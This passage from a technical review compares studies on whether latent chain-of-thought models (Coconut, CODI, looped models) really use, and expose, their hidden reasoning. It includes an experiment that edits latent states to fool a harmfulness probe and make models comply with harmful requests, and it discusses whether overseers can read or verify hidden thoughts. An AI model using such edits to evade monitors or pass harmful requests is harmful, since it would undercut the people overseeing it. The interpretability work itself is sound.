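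The missing results are probably not stored in a form less like natural language. On long chains with a modulus of 50, linear probes also failed to find the earlier results, even though probes don't need the vectors to resemble words. With prime moduli, the model mostly failed the task, so there may have been little correct reasoning to find.

### Coconut models that ignored the changes

*Do Latent Tokens Think?* reached a much more negative conclusion about Coconut. Zhang, Tang and colleagues trained four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters to use five latent thoughts, and compared the effects of changing these thoughts with the effects of changing written reasoning.

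In one test, researchers swapped the reasoning between questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that covers many academic subjects, so each model had to answer one question after receiving the reasoning for another.

| Model | Accuracy with written reasoning, before and after the swap | Answers changed | Accuracy with latent thoughts, before and after the swap | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
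| Llama 3 8B | 62.8% → 43.4% | 52.8% | 60.9% → 61.0% | 17.9% |
| Llama 2 7B | 75.2% → 25.3% | 73.1% | 39.7% → 40.6% | 7.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 75.2% → 37.3% | 62.3% | 71.3% → 69.9% | 11.4% |
| Falcon 3 7B | 70.5% → 23.7% | 74.9% | 74.4% → 71.0% | 23.1% |

Replacing a question's latent thoughts with those from a different question changed some answers but hardly affected accuracy. If the original thoughts had carried the reasoning for the question, accuracy should have fallen much further.

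Zhang, Tang and colleagues also tried smaller, targeted changes. They trained a probe to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, then looked for the smallest change to a hidden state e that would bring the probe's probability of "harmful" below a threshold:

minimise |ε| subject to P(e + εv) ≤ P₀ and ‖v‖ = 1

Here v is the direction of the change and ε is its size. If the model uses the information that the probe detects, the change should make it more willing to comply with harmful requests. Changes to written reasoning succeeded in 50.0% of cases for Llama 3 and 57.9% for Llama 2, while changes to latent thoughts succeeded in 5.0% and 0%. For Qwen, the two rates were close, at 11.9% and 9.6%. In a similar test of making the models sound happier, editing the latent thoughts changed the success rate by less than five points in every model.

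The paper concludes that latent thoughts are placeholders that contain little reasoning, but its evidence better supports a narrower conclusion. The models had learned latent reasoning only on PrOntoQA, the logic puzzles on which Dilgren and Wiegreffe found latent thoughts almost unnecessary. The paper then tested the models on exam questions, harmful requests and personality. Their latent thoughts had never needed to carry the information that these tests were meant to change.

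Zhang, Tang and colleagues also trained Coconut directly on MMLU, but made option C correct in about 75% of the training questions. On a balanced test, about 70% of the model's wrong answers were C, compared with about 30% after ordinary training. They trained another version on questions preceded by a passage related to the correct answer. Its accuracy was nearly 100% when the passage pointed to the right answer, 13% without a passage and almost zero when the passage pointed to a wrong answer.

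These models clearly learned shortcuts, but the experiment doesn't show that latent reasoning caused them. Errors that followed the misleading passage rose from 20% after the first epoch, or round of training, to almost 100% after the second, when latent thoughts first replaced written steps. But the second epoch also added more training on biased data. A matched control model trained with written reasoning throughout would separate the two explanations.

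### Edits that steer larger models

Chang and colleagues tested both Coconut and CODI in models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, mostly on maths problems, and found that some changes to latent thoughts have large effects. In the most successful edit, they changed the second latent thought by one step in the direction that most increased the probability of the correct answer:

z′ = z − η ‖z‖ g / ‖g‖

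where g is the gradient of the loss, the direction in which a small change raises the loss fastest, and η sets the size of the step. Another edit rotated the vector towards one taken from an example with the desired answer.

| Change | Answers that changed |
|---|---|
| Remove all latent thoughts | 10.7% |
| Keep only the first latent thought | 8.7% |
| Rotate one thought towards the answer | 21.5% |
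| Move one thought along the gradient | 24.1% |
| Insert all latent thoughts from another problem | 2.5% |
| Insert written reasoning from another problem | 95.0% |

The gradient edit changed more than twice as many answers as removing the latent thoughts, but it may have done so through directions the model never uses on its own. Chang and colleagues compared the edits with removals and transplants, but a random edit of the same size would be a better control.

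The transplant comes closer to testing what latent thoughts contain. If they faithfully record a solution, inserting those from another problem should often change the answer, as inserting written reasoning does. It changed the answer in only 2.5% of cases. Chang and colleagues still interpret the transplant as transferring a reasoning plan, because 48.3% of the shifts were towards the other problem's answer, compared with 30.0% for written reasoning. This is weak support for their interpretation, since random shifts in either direction could produce a similar figure.

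They also developed versions of these edits to improve accuracy without further training. On maths, accuracy rose by 0.4 to 1.8 percentage points. For example, the gradient edit raised the accuracy of Coconut on Qwen3-8B from 50.4% to 52.2% on school maths. All the reported changes were positive, including those on commonsense questions, so the edits probably do something useful. But a small improvement in accuracy doesn't show what the original vectors meant.

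### Why the results differ

The results seem to depend most on whether the model needed its latent thoughts in the first place.

| Study | Model and task | What the researchers replaced | Effect on the answer | Did the model need its latent thoughts? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six researchers, December 2025 | CODI, 1 billion parameters; three-step maths | One vector | Sometimes changed to the predicted number | Partly: they added 4.9 points on school maths |
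| *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* | CODI, three layers; two-step arithmetic | One hidden state | Up to 90.1% changed to the other problem's answer | Yes: accuracy fell to 3.8% when the answer position could not read them or their markers |
| *Do Latent Tokens Think?* | Coconut, 7 to 8 billion parameters; exam questions | All five vectors | 7.8% to 23.1% changed | Probably not: training used puzzles that don't require them |
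| Chang and colleagues | Coconut and CODI, 3 to 8 billion parameters; mostly maths | All vectors | 2.5% changed | Rarely: removing them changed 10.7% of answers |

When removing every latent thought changes only a tenth of a model's answers, replacing them with others is unlikely to change many more. Such a result is weak evidence about whether latent thoughts are interpretable in a model that relies on them. How much a model relies on them also varies with the task. Aswal and colleagues found that without its latent thoughts, Coconut lost most of its maths accuracy but solved logic puzzles just as well. Larger models may rely on them less because they can do more of the calculation while processing the question, but these studies differ in too many other ways to confirm this.

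The six researchers used problems with two intermediate values, about the most that Liang and Pan's model reliably kept. A study of problems with more steps could find far fewer stored results in the same kind of model.

The studies also change the vectors in different ways. A swap from another problem replaces everything in a vector, whereas Zhang, Tang and colleagues made the smallest change that would get a probe to give the intended output. In a stable system, the effect of a small change fades over successive steps. *Interpreting Latent CoT Reasoning as Dynamical Systems* classifies CODI as stable but Coconut as unstable, so small changes to Coconut's thoughts should grow. If that also holds for the larger Coconut models, the lack of effect on their answers is more likely to mean that the answers didn't depend on the vectors.

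The result can also depend on where researchers make the change. In CODI, later positions draw on the keys and values that each layer computes and caches for attention, and the last latent vector does not pass directly to the answer. In *Latent Reasoning Sprint #3*, adding directions to CODI's hidden states did not work, but editing the cached keys and values did. However, *Latent Reasoning Sprint #4* reports that this editing did no better than a random vector passed through the model in the same way.

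### Backup routes and unnatural vectors

In Liang and Pan's model, copies in other thoughts probably hid the effect of changing the fifth thought. Removing every latent thought avoids this problem. But Aswal and colleagues point out that a model may switch to another circuit when its latent thoughts are missing, even if it uses them when they are present.

The experiment with blurred numbers blocks the most obvious backup route, but the model had never processed a question whose hidden states were averages over 50 versions. Some of the lost accuracy may come from this unfamiliar input rather than the missing numbers. Averaged latent vectors are also unfamiliar, but they seem to cause little trouble, since same-value averages left accuracy unchanged.

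The successful swaps may also have transferred a problem's original numbers instead of the calculated value. The six researchers used only ten sets of numbers in these patching tests, so many prompts with the same intermediate values may also have had the same original numbers. In the team problem, the vector could then contain 3 and 5 instead of 8. Liang and Pan's swaps have the same weakness, because problems with different intermediate results also have different inputs.

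The readouts make this alternative less likely, since the 8 itself appears in them. A stricter test would take the replacement from a problem where the 8 comes from 6 + 2. If the answer stayed the same with that replacement, but changed as predicted with one from a problem where the sum was 9, that would be much stronger evidence that the model uses the sum.

### The role of written steps

Liang and Pan also varied CODI's training on chains of 31 steps. The last intermediate results remained decodable when they removed only the term that matches hidden states between written and latent reasoning, but not when they also removed the training on written steps. This supports the view that training on written steps, more than the matching term, makes CODI's latent thoughts readable.

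The written steps in this task were only sequences of numbers, so the result is about supervision by written steps, not about ties to ordinary language. Latent states can sometimes be readable even without such supervision. Liang and Pan could decode the whole series of intermediate results from a three-layer model that had learned to answer five-step problems without any reasoning trace. In a five-layer version, they could decode almost none of the series.

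## Comparing models with tighter and looser ties to language

Liang and Pan's experiments suggest that training on written steps makes latent thoughts readable, but they used small models and one artificial task. Cui and colleagues compared a wider range of methods, testing Coconut, CODI, SIM-CoT and CoLaR versions of GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B on school maths and on ProsQA, the harder of the two sets of logic puzzles. CoLaR and SIM-CoT both count as strongly supervised, and the SIM-CoT models here build on CODI.

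### Adding noise to latent thoughts

After the latent stretch and before the answer, Cui and colleagues added random noise to the latent vector:

z′ = z + ε

Each number in the noise vector ε has mean 0 and standard deviation 100. For GPT-2, the noise has a typical length of 100 × √768 ≈ 2,771, more than 100 times the average length of a latent thought. A model that relies on the latent thought should fail, while one that uses a shortcut from the question should still answer correctly. For comparison, the same noise was added to the last token of written reasoning.

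| Method | Supervision | Maths, Llama | Maths, GPT-2 | Puzzles, Llama | Puzzles, GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut | Weak | 37.0% → 20.6% | 34.1% → 3.8% | 99.4% → 99.4% | 97.8% → 89.0% |
| CODI | Weak | 55.6% → 27.5% | 43.6% → 8.9% | 100.0% → 99.6% | 80.8% → 80.8% |
| SIM-CoT | Strong | 56.0% → 10.1% | 42.2% → 7.1% | 100.0% → 97.6% | 80.6% → 75.6% |
| CoLaR | Strong | 25.2% → 3.3% | 18.4% → 2.8% | 98.2% → 60.9% | 77.5% → 46.8% |
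| Written reasoning | – | 61.7% → 0.0% | 43.6% → 0.1% | 90.6% → 0.4% | 81.0% → 0.0% |

The Llama results on maths fit Cui and colleagues' conclusion that stronger supervision reduces shortcuts. Coconut and CODI kept about half of their accuracy under noise, while SIM-CoT kept 18% and CoLaR 13%. Removing the latent thoughts gave a similar result. CODI still solved about 30% of the problems, while CoLaR solved almost none.

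The other columns fit less well. On maths with GPT-2, Coconut kept only 11% of its accuracy, a smaller share than either strongly supervised method. On the puzzles, SIM-CoT on Llama still answered 97.6% correctly, so matching each thought to a written step did not stop it from using a shortcut. Only CoLaR lost much of its puzzle accuracy. It was also by far the least accurate method on maths, so its dependence on latent thoughts doesn't mean they contain good reasoning.

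A drop in accuracy under this much noise is also hard to interpret. Each puzzle offers two answers, so guessing would give about 50%, but accuracy with written reasoning fell to almost zero. The noise must have stopped the model from giving valid answers, rather than just removing information. Accuracy that persists despite the noise is more informative, because it shows that the model does not need the original vector.

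CODI and SIM-CoT are the fairest pair to compare because they share most of their training and are about equally accurate. On maths with Llama, noise reduced CODI's accuracy to 27.5% and SIM-CoT's to 10.1%, which is good evidence that SIM-CoT's supervision of each step reduced shortcuts in that case. With GPT-2, the difference was less than two percentage points.

### Removing Coconut's shortcut without strong supervision

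Cui and colleagues also made Coconut depend on its latent thoughts without giving those thoughts any targets. They noticed that Coconut loses some of what it learned in early training. When it stops after a few latent thoughts, it should write out the remaining steps, but it often jumps to the answer, as it learned to do in the last stage. They therefore kept mixing in examples from earlier stages. At stage k, the share of examples from stage i is proportional to i + 1, so at stage 3 a tenth of the examples still contain the full written reasoning. This raised GPT-2's accuracy on school maths from 34.1% to 41.1%.

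For the puzzles, the early stages also use a narrower loss, which covers only the next written step after the latent thoughts instead of all the remaining steps and the answer. This gives the model less opportunity to learn a direct route from the question to the answer.

| Version of Coconut on GPT-2 | Puzzle accuracy without noise | With noise |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 97.8% | 97.8% |
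| Examples from earlier stages | 97.4% | 94.8% |
| Loss on the next step only | 93.6% | 93.8% |
| Both changes | 93.6% | 4.4% |

The 97.8% for ordinary Coconut under noise conflicts with the 89.0% in the main comparison, but combining the two changes has a far larger effect than this discrepancy. The combined version is still weakly supervised by Cui and colleagues' definition, because training shapes its latent thoughts only through later text. Strong supervision is therefore not necessary to prevent shortcuts, and SIM-CoT shows that it is not sufficient either.

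### Counting possible answers

According to Cui and colleagues, a drawback of strong supervision is that it leaves less room in each thought for alternative solutions. To measure this, they let each model finish its latent thoughts, sampled 100 answers to every maths problem and counted the distinct ones. They used the version of Coconut that trains on examples from earlier stages.

| Method | Supervision | Average distinct answers, GPT-2 | Average distinct answers, Llama |
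|---|---|---|---|
| Improved Coconut | Weak | 15.8 | 10.0 |
| CODI | Weak | 13.0 | 6.4 |
| SIM-CoT | Strong | 13.6 | 7.5 |
| CoLaR | Strong | 3.2 | 7.6 |

The claimed trade-off rests mostly on the contrast between Coconut and CoLaR on GPT-2. On Llama, both strongly supervised methods gave more distinct answers than CODI. SIM-CoT also gave slightly more than CODI on GPT-2, even though it is CODI with strong supervision added. Cui and colleagues suggest that CODI's shortcuts might reduce its variety, but then the number of distinct answers would depend on shortcuts as well as on what the latent thoughts contain.

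The number of distinct answers is also an indirect measure of how many alternatives a thought contains, because a thought that contains one number imprecisely could lead to as many distinct answers as one that contains several clear candidates. The extra variety also did not make CODI more accurate with GPT-2. At least one of its 100 answers was correct for 70.4% of problems, but its most common answer was correct for only 42.2%, slightly below the 43.6% it scored when it answered once.

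### The claim that Coconut searches in parallel

The interest in alternatives comes from Hao and colleagues, who argued that Coconut performs a breadth-first search. A ProsQA puzzle is a network of categories, in which "Every A is a B" is a link from A to B. A breadth-first search follows all the links from the starting point at once, then all the links from the categories it has reached:

F(0) = {start}

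F(k+1) = every category one link beyond a category in F(k)

The set F(k) is the search frontier. A model that reasons in writing has to commit to one path, and Hao and colleagues found that it often reached the wrong category or made up a link. They stopped Coconut after a few latent thoughts, made it write the rest of its reasoning, and measured the probability of each possible next category. The probability was spread across several categories early on and later concentrated on those that led to the answer. They interpreted this as a search that gradually discards poor paths. Accuracy also rose with the number of latent thoughts.

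Dilgren and Wiegreffe object that Coconut trains on reasoning that is part latent and part written, so its ability to continue in words is unsurprising and does not show that it needs the search. They expect that forcing it to answer immediately would have given the same result as their own early-stopping test. The written part could also explain the rise in accuracy, because with few latent thoughts the model had to write most of the chain in words, which gave it more chances to invent a link.

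Cui and colleagues tested the search claim on maths, where GPT-2 relies more on its latent thoughts. They ran the first part of the reasoning in latent thoughts and then sampled 100 written continuations. These contained an average of 18.8 distinct next steps after one latent step, 20.4 after two and 15.8 after five. When the first part was in words, the average fell from 3.7 to 1.3.

One argument is that a true breadth-first search would keep accumulating possibilities, so the decline must come from pruning. But a search could also narrow because a problem has fewer sensible continuations near its end. The wide range of continuations after latent steps is better evidence that the thoughts leave several options open, though it doesn't show whether the model explores those options or is just unsure.

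### Search patterns without the proposed mechanism

Aswal and colleagues looked for the same pattern in control models. Their pause-token model resembles the filler-token version of Coconut that Hao and colleagues trained on the same schedule. The pause-token model can compute at each thought position by attending to the question and earlier positions. However, it cannot feed a finished hidden state back into its first layer, which is how Coconut is supposed to advance the search.

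Aswal and colleagues' perturbed Coconut keeps the feedback but disrupts the schedule by giving each training step a 30% chance of using a stage other than the current one. They also applied the readouts to a GPT-2 trained on ordinary written reasoning and to a GPT-2 with no training on the puzzles. Neither model had learned to use thought positions, so the researchers forced these positions into the input.

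After k thoughts, they added the word "Every" and calculated the probability that the model would continue with each category k links from the start:

p(category) = p(token 1 | context, "Every") × p(token 2 | context, "Every", token 1) × …

If the model searches as Hao and colleagues proposed, the probability should start spread out and then concentrate on the correct path. The entropy below measures this spread. It ranges from 0, when one category has all the probability, to 1, when all categories are equally likely.

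| GPT-2 model | Correct category ranked first, after one thought | After four thoughts | Entropy after one thought | After four thoughts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 65.1% | 92.9% | 0.47 | 0.14 |
| Pause tokens | 64.9% | 97.3% | 0.51 | 0.13 |
| Perturbed Coconut | 90.7% | 70.9% | 0.46 | 0.38 |
| CODI | 64.4% | 78.6% | 0.33 | 0.19 |
| Written reasoning | 83.9% | 70.3% | 0.15 | 0.27 |

The pause-token model reproduced Coconut's pattern almost exactly, so the pattern does not require feedback. The perturbed Coconut had feedback but became less accurate with each additional link. The training schedule seems to shape this readout more than the supposed search mechanism does. The pause-token model also matched Coconut on Llama.

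The figures can also be explained without search. After one thought, Coconut and the pause-token model on GPT-2 gave all the candidates together a probability that rounds to zero, so the even spread among them is weak evidence that either model was considering several paths. Categories three or four links from the start often include the answer, which the question names. A model that already knew the answer would rank the correct category higher at those distances without searching.

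### Scratchpad patterns in control models

Aswal and colleagues ran a similar test on the maths problems, where earlier studies had interpreted CODI's latent thoughts as a scratchpad for intermediate results. They decoded every thought position and calculated the hit rate, the share of positions that matched an intermediate result in the gold trace. They also removed all the thoughts to see how much accuracy depended on them.

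| Model | Hit rate, GPT-2 | Accuracy with and without thoughts, GPT-2 | Hit rate, Llama | Accuracy with and without thoughts, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CODI | 41.5% | 41.8% → 25.6% | 30.2% | 44.6% → 23.5% |
| Coconut | 45.4% | 35.7% → 7.7% | 72.5% | 33.2% → 12.1% |
| Perturbed Coconut | 42.1% | 30.8% → 39.1% | 9.0% | 51.7% → 49.4% |
| Pause tokens | 62.1% | 26.4% → 21.4% | 58.2% | 26.8% → 3.9% |
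| Written reasoning | 28.2% | 41.9% | 27.4% | 53.3% |
| Base model | 0.4% | 1.4% | 30.7% | 7.7% |

A high hit rate is weak evidence that a model reasons well. On GPT-2, the pause-token model had the highest hit rate and the lowest accuracy of the four models with thought positions. The base version of Llama solved only 7.7% of the problems, but its hit rate was slightly higher than CODI's. Some of these hits may be coincidences, for instance when an intermediate result also appears in the question. Even so, ordinary pretraining can produce a hit rate on Llama at least as high as CODI's.

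On GPT-2, CODI's hit rates at the first four positions alternated between high and low, at 75.1%, 0.5%, 73.0% and 0.4%. The model trained on written reasoning also alternated, but less sharply, at 51.6%, 7.1%, 40.6% and 10.3%. On Llama, CODI's hit rates did not alternate regularly.

The control rules out feedback as the only source of the readable numbers, but leaves open whether the pause-token model uses them. Removing the thought positions cut that model's accuracy on Llama from 26.8% to 3.9%, so it depends on something it computes there. It might calculate intermediate results at the pause tokens and then use them.

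The perturbed Coconut on GPT-2 performed better without its latent thoughts. Aswal and colleagues take this as evidence that dependence on latent thoughts varies, but the model may have switched to written reasoning. Its disrupted training schedule kept returning to examples with written steps, and on the puzzles it gave the correct next category a probability of 0.84 before any latent thought. Its maths accuracy without latent thoughts, 39.1%, is also close to the written-reasoning model's 41.9%. If so, removing its latent thoughts tests its written reasoning rather than its ability to answer without intermediate steps.

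Removing the thoughts changed accuracy on the puzzles by at most 0.2 points in every model except the perturbed GPT-2 Coconut, whose accuracy fell from 96.0% to 91.8%.

### Restoring thoughts in a corrupted run

To allow for backup routes, Aswal and colleagues also used causal tracing, a form of patching. They ran the model on a problem with a different answer, restored hidden states from the original problem at chosen positions, and measured how far the original output returned:

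recovery = 1 − D(original, patched) / D(original, corrupted)

Here D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's output distributions. A recovery of 1 means that the restored states bring back the original output completely, and 0 means that they have no effect. The average divergences for GPT-2 imply these recoveries:

| Model and task | Restore the question | Restore all thoughts |
|---|---|---|
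| Coconut, puzzles | 0.90 | 0.07 |
| Coconut, maths | 0.52 | 0.69 |
| CODI, maths | 0.60 | 0.48 |
| Pause tokens, maths | 0.54 | 0.43 |

Coconut's output depends almost entirely on the question in the puzzles, but on maths its latent thoughts can largely override a wrong question. The pause-token model's thoughts also restore much of the original output, so they contain information that the model uses even though it has no feedback. On Llama, Coconut's thoughts had a much weaker effect, with a recovery of about 0.20 on maths.

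### A few influential directions

A latent thought in GPT-2 has 768 dimensions, and the model may be sensitive to only some of them. To find these, Aswal and colleagues calculated how a small change in each thought would affect the loss on the correct answer. They collected these gradients across many problems and kept the smallest set of directions B that accounted for 95% of their total energy, or summed squared size. They then changed each thought along these directions only:

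h′ = h + (α − 1) B Bᵀ h

Setting α to 0 removes that part of the thought, while a value above 1 amplifies it.

On maths, Coconut needed an average of 127 directions and CODI 36. Removing these directions lowered Coconut's accuracy from 35.7% to 9.2%, almost as low as when its thoughts were removed entirely. Removing an equal number of random directions lowered it only to 34.6%. Removing CODI's 36 directions lowered its accuracy only from 41.8% to 35.7%, but removing its thoughts entirely lowered it by about 16 points, so much of what CODI uses must lie outside those directions.

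On the puzzles, removing the directions had almost no effect, but amplifying them 100 times changed 34.4% of Coconut's answers, compared with 1.2% for random directions. Aswal and colleagues infer that the thoughts have some influence even on tasks where the model does not need them. But no ordinary latent thought would be amplified that much, so the result shows that the thoughts can steer the model, not that they normally do. The same amplification hardly changed CODI's puzzle answers.

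Restricting a readout to the influential directions could make it less likely to decode by-products. But Aswal and colleagues acknowledge that the gradients show where a model is sensitive, not what the directions mean. They did not test whether the numbers found with the logit lens lie in these directions.

They also looked for simpler signs that a model was using its thoughts. With GPT-2, the thoughts barely changed between steps on the puzzles, but changed considerably on maths in Coconut and CODI. The amount of change seemed to match how much the models relied on the thoughts. With Llama, however, Coconut's thoughts were almost static on maths, even though removing them lowered its score by 21 points. An overseer therefore could not replace an intervention, such as removing the thoughts, with a measure of how much they change.

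### Models trained from scratch

The latent reasoning models discussed so far all began as ordinary language models. *The Illusion of Superposition?*, by Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach, examines whether that history prevents a latent thought from holding several candidates at once, which the paper calls superposition. It compares Soft Thinking, which uses mixtures without further training, with pretrained models given Coconut training and small models trained from random weights to reason in latent space. An earlier version, *The Illusion of Superposition in Latent CoT via Soft Thinking*, covered only the first two and found no superposition in either.

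The idea had theoretical support. *Reasoning by Superposition* (2025) argued that a model could represent a whole search frontier in one vector, roughly as a sum of the embeddings of the categories in it. To test this on a trained Coconut model, the study took the inner product of each latent thought with each category's embedding, a number that grows when the two vectors share a direction. In one of three runs, the averages were:

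| Categories | First thought | Fourth thought |
|---|---|---|
| Not reachable from the start | −0.37 | −0.25 |
| Reachable | 3.59 | 0.61 |
| On the search frontier | 5.09 | 2.27 |
| On the best path | 6.41 | 9.48 |

The other two runs gave similar results. The first thought resembles several reachable categories, while the fourth mainly resembles the category on the best path. A narrowing search would produce this pattern, but similarity alone doesn't show that the model uses the other categories.

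Rizvi-Martel and colleagues tested whether their models needed the thoughts by removing them and comparing the probabilities of the two possible answers.

| Model | Accuracy with latent thoughts | Without |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, pretrained | 99.0% | 99.0% |
| SmolLM2 135M, pretrained | 93.3% | 92.3% |
| SmolLM2 1.7B, pretrained | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| 2 layers, from scratch | 96.0% | 30.9% |
| 4 layers, from scratch | 96.9% | 33.2% |
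| 8 layers, from scratch | 83.4% | 67.9% |
| 12 layers, from scratch | 71.7% | 54.4% |

The figures for models trained from scratch are averages over three runs. In the pretrained GPT-2, the final answer dominated the readout from the start. In the two-layer models, the correct next category usually ranked highest, but the other categories one link away still had a substantial share of the probability.

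Rizvi-Martel and colleagues conclude that only models trained from scratch use superposition, and that adding layers does not cause shortcuts. Their repeated runs contradict the second conclusion. The gap between accuracy with and without latent thoughts shrank from 65 points in two-layer models to 15 in eight-layer models, and the readouts of the deeper models showed the answer early. With more layers, a model can do more of the search while it reads the question. Pretrained GPT-2 has 12 layers, so its shortcut may come partly from its depth.

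The width of the vectors also mattered. Two-layer models with 128-number vectors scored 67.1% and barely relied on their latent thoughts, while those with 768-number vectors scored well and relied on them heavily. But GPT-2's vectors also have 768 numbers, so width cannot explain why GPT-2 used a shortcut.

### The effect of language pretraining

To explain the difference between the models, Rizvi-Martel and colleagues studied Pythia-1B, an open language model with saved copies from throughout its training. They gave it equally weighted mixtures of random token embeddings and applied the logit lens at each layer. In the finished model, the entropy of the resulting token distribution fell sharply in the last layers, as it would if one token were taking most of the probability. In a copy with random weights, the entropy stayed high. Across the saved copies, the last-layer entropy fell gradually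 during training.

The experiment shows that pretrained models make confident predictions, but not that they have discarded the other candidates in earlier layers. A network with random weights has learned nothing about which token comes next, so its output would be spread out even for a single token. The experiment therefore doesn't establish that pretraining destroys the superposition by teaching a model to commit to one token. If pretraining did have that effect, a strong natural-language prior would be an obstacle to parallel search.

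Training on written steps did not have the same effect. Some of the two-layer models learned to write the steps before they learned latent reasoning, and their readouts still gave substantial probability to several candidates. These models used an artificial vocabulary of 40 tokens, so they learned written reasoning without learning a natural language.

The pretrained models and those trained from scratch also had different training objectives. The small models had to predict the i-th category on the path after i latent thoughts, whereas the pretrained ones had to write all the remaining steps and the answer. Cui and colleagues' next-step loss closely resembles the small models' objective, and combined with earlier examples it made a pretrained GPT-2 depend on its latent thoughts, so pretraining does not make a shortcut inevitable. The objective may explain much of the difference that Rizvi-Martel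 and colleagues attribute to pretraining.

A training objective can also produce superposition by design. *MUX* (2026) trains each latent thought toward a target that combines several tokens, so one thought can represent a full step of a breadth-first search. Finding several candidates in such a thought would mostly confirm that the training had worked.

### A search that passes causal tests

*Not All Thinking is Created Equal* (Cheng and Zhang, 2026) provides the best evidence that latent thoughts can carry out a search. Cheng and Zhang trained five versions of a four-layer network from random weights on 400,000 puzzles with paths of three to six links. One version answered at once, one wrote out its reasoning and one used six pause tokens. The other two used six latent thoughts and were trained without written steps. In one of these, the bottleneck version, the answer could draw only on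 the latent thoughts, not directly on the question.

Most versions did well on puzzles of the length they had trained on, but on paths of seven to twelve links the two latent versions did best and written reasoning did worst. The other versions had learned local shortcuts. In the training puzzles, for example, the correct category tended to have fewer incoming links than the wrong one. Cheng and Zhang reversed this difference without changing the answer, which strongly affected the immediate-answer and pause-token versions but affected the latent ones much less.

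They then tested whether the model used its latent thoughts to search. For each puzzle, they made a copy and swapped the destinations of two links at a chosen distance from the start, which changed the correct answer. They transferred one latent thought from the copy to the original and let the model compute the remaining thoughts. If the search moves outward from the start, a swap near the start should affect early thoughts, and a more distant swap should affect only later ones. This pattern was clear in the bottleneck version, weaker in the other latent version, and absent in the pause-token version.

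Cheng and Zhang also found that eight of the model's 20 attention heads and feed-forward networks were enough to reproduce 90.9% of the full model's choices on new, longer puzzles, compared with 55.8% for eight chosen at random. One attention head used the current thought to look up links. For a statement "A is B", its keys identified A and its values supplied B, which became part of the next thought.

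This model was not pretrained on natural language and had no written steps to imitate, but researchers could explain its latent reasoning in more detail than CODI's. That counts against the idea that a weak natural-language prior makes latent thoughts hard to interpret. However, Cheng and Zhang knew which search the puzzles required, so they could build precise tests for it without translating the thoughts into words. This would be much harder for a model solving an unfamiliar problem. The bottleneck probably also made the search easier to find, because the latent version without one gave less clear results.

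### What the comparisons vary

None of these studies changes only the tie to language.

| Comparison | Main difference | Other differences |
|---|---|---|
| Weak and strong supervision | Whether latent thoughts have targets from written steps | Type of target, training settings and accuracy |
| CODI and SIM-CoT | An added decoder for written steps | For the puzzles, 20 rounds of training against 40 |
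| Coconut and pause tokens | Feedback between thoughts | Accuracy on maths |
| Coconut and perturbed Coconut | Order of the training stages | More late practice at writing steps |
| Pretrained models and models trained from scratch | Language pretraining | Vocabulary, training objective and often depth |
| Cheng and Zhang's five versions | How the model reasons before it answers | Only one version trains on written steps, and it has no latent thoughts |

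Aswal and colleagues' pause-token control is the most carefully matched, but it has the same natural-language prior as Coconut, so it tests the effect of feedback on a readout rather than the effect of language. Cui and colleagues vary the supervision, but they measure how much models need their latent thoughts and how varied the models' answers are, not how often a readout misleads. Their results therefore can't show whether thoughts tied weakly or strongly to language are easier to interpret.

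Cheng and Zhang's bottleneck model would be a good starting point for a direct test because it has to use its latent thoughts. Researchers could train one version with a decoder for written steps and another without, match their accuracy on longer puzzles, and compare how often changing a decoded category changes the answer as predicted.

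## Models that loop their layers from pretraining on

Looped models learn latent reasoning during pretraining, without written steps that show what each repetition of their layers should compute. Dilgren and Wiegreffe warned that the logit lens might fail on this kind of model. Unlike Cheng and Zhang's bottleneck model, looped models can have billions of parameters and learn from ordinary text, so researchers don't know in advance what the loops compute.

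### How Huginn and Ouro process a word

Huginn, an open research model, has 3.5 billion parameters but only eight distinct layers. Two layers at the start form the prelude, two at the end form the coda, and the model repeats the four in between. Lu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Chain-of-Thought?*, unroll this design into one long stack. The prelude first turns the text into vectors e. The four middle layers, R1 to R4, start from random noise s(0) and run r times:

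s(i) = R4(R3(R2(R1(e, s(i−1)))))

The coda C and the output matrix W then convert the last state into a prediction:

p(next token) = softmax(W C(s(r)))

With 16 loops, each token passes through 2 + 4 × 16 + 2 = 68 layers. The vectors e enter every loop, so the model can use the question in each one. On the pens problem, Huginn could compute 12 in an early loop and 10 in a later one before writing anything, but it could also reach 10 another way.

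Ouro repeats its entire stack of layers, normally four times, and has no prelude or coda. In *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), researchers at ByteDance and several universities describe training versions with 1.4 and 2.6 billion parameters on 7.7 trillion tokens. After each loop t, a small exit gate estimates the probability λ(t) of stopping there. The probability that the model stops at loop t and no earlier is

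p(t) = λ(t) × (1 − λ(1)) × … × (1 − λ(t−1))

and the last loop receives whatever probability remains. If the gate gives 0.2, 0.5 and 0.5 after the first three loops, the four stopping probabilities are 0.2, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.2. A user who sets a threshold of 0.7 would get the output of the third loop, where the running total reaches 0.8.

The same probabilities weight the training loss:

L = p(1) ℓ(1) + p(2) ℓ(2) + p(3) ℓ(3) + p(4) ℓ(4) − β H(p)

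Here ℓ(t) is the negative log of the probability the model gives to the correct next token after loop t. H(p) is the entropy of the stopping probabilities, and β sets its weight. Without the entropy term, the gate tends to put nearly all the stopping probability on the last loop.

Both models still learn by predicting text, so they keep most of their natural-language prior. Only the intermediate steps lack written reasoning to imitate, and this is just partly true of Ouro, because each loop has to produce a good guess at the next word through the output matrix. The logit lens should therefore work at the end of each Ouro loop.

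However, each loop is trained to predict the next word, not the next step of the calculation. If the model has to answer the pens problem at once, training pushes every loop towards the answer, 10, and none towards the intermediate result, 12. A readout may then show four versions of the answer and no reasoning. Zhu and colleagues conclude that Ouro's successive states are more faithful than written reasoning because they agree better with the final output. Some of that agreement comes from training all the loops on the same target.

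### Two lenses on the same state

Lu and colleagues looked for step-by-step reasoning in Huginn with sums such as (9 + 8) × 2, which combine three one-digit numbers. They told the model to give only the answer, showed it four examples and used 16 loops. They decoded the state after every layer in two ways. The logit lens applies W directly, while their coda lens first runs the state through the coda, as the model itself does at the end:

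logit lens: W s

coda lens: W C(s)

Both also include the model's usual rescaling. On 100 sums, the two lenses gave nearly opposite results. These are some of the top tokens from one example:

| State after | Logit lens | Coda lens |
|---|---|---|
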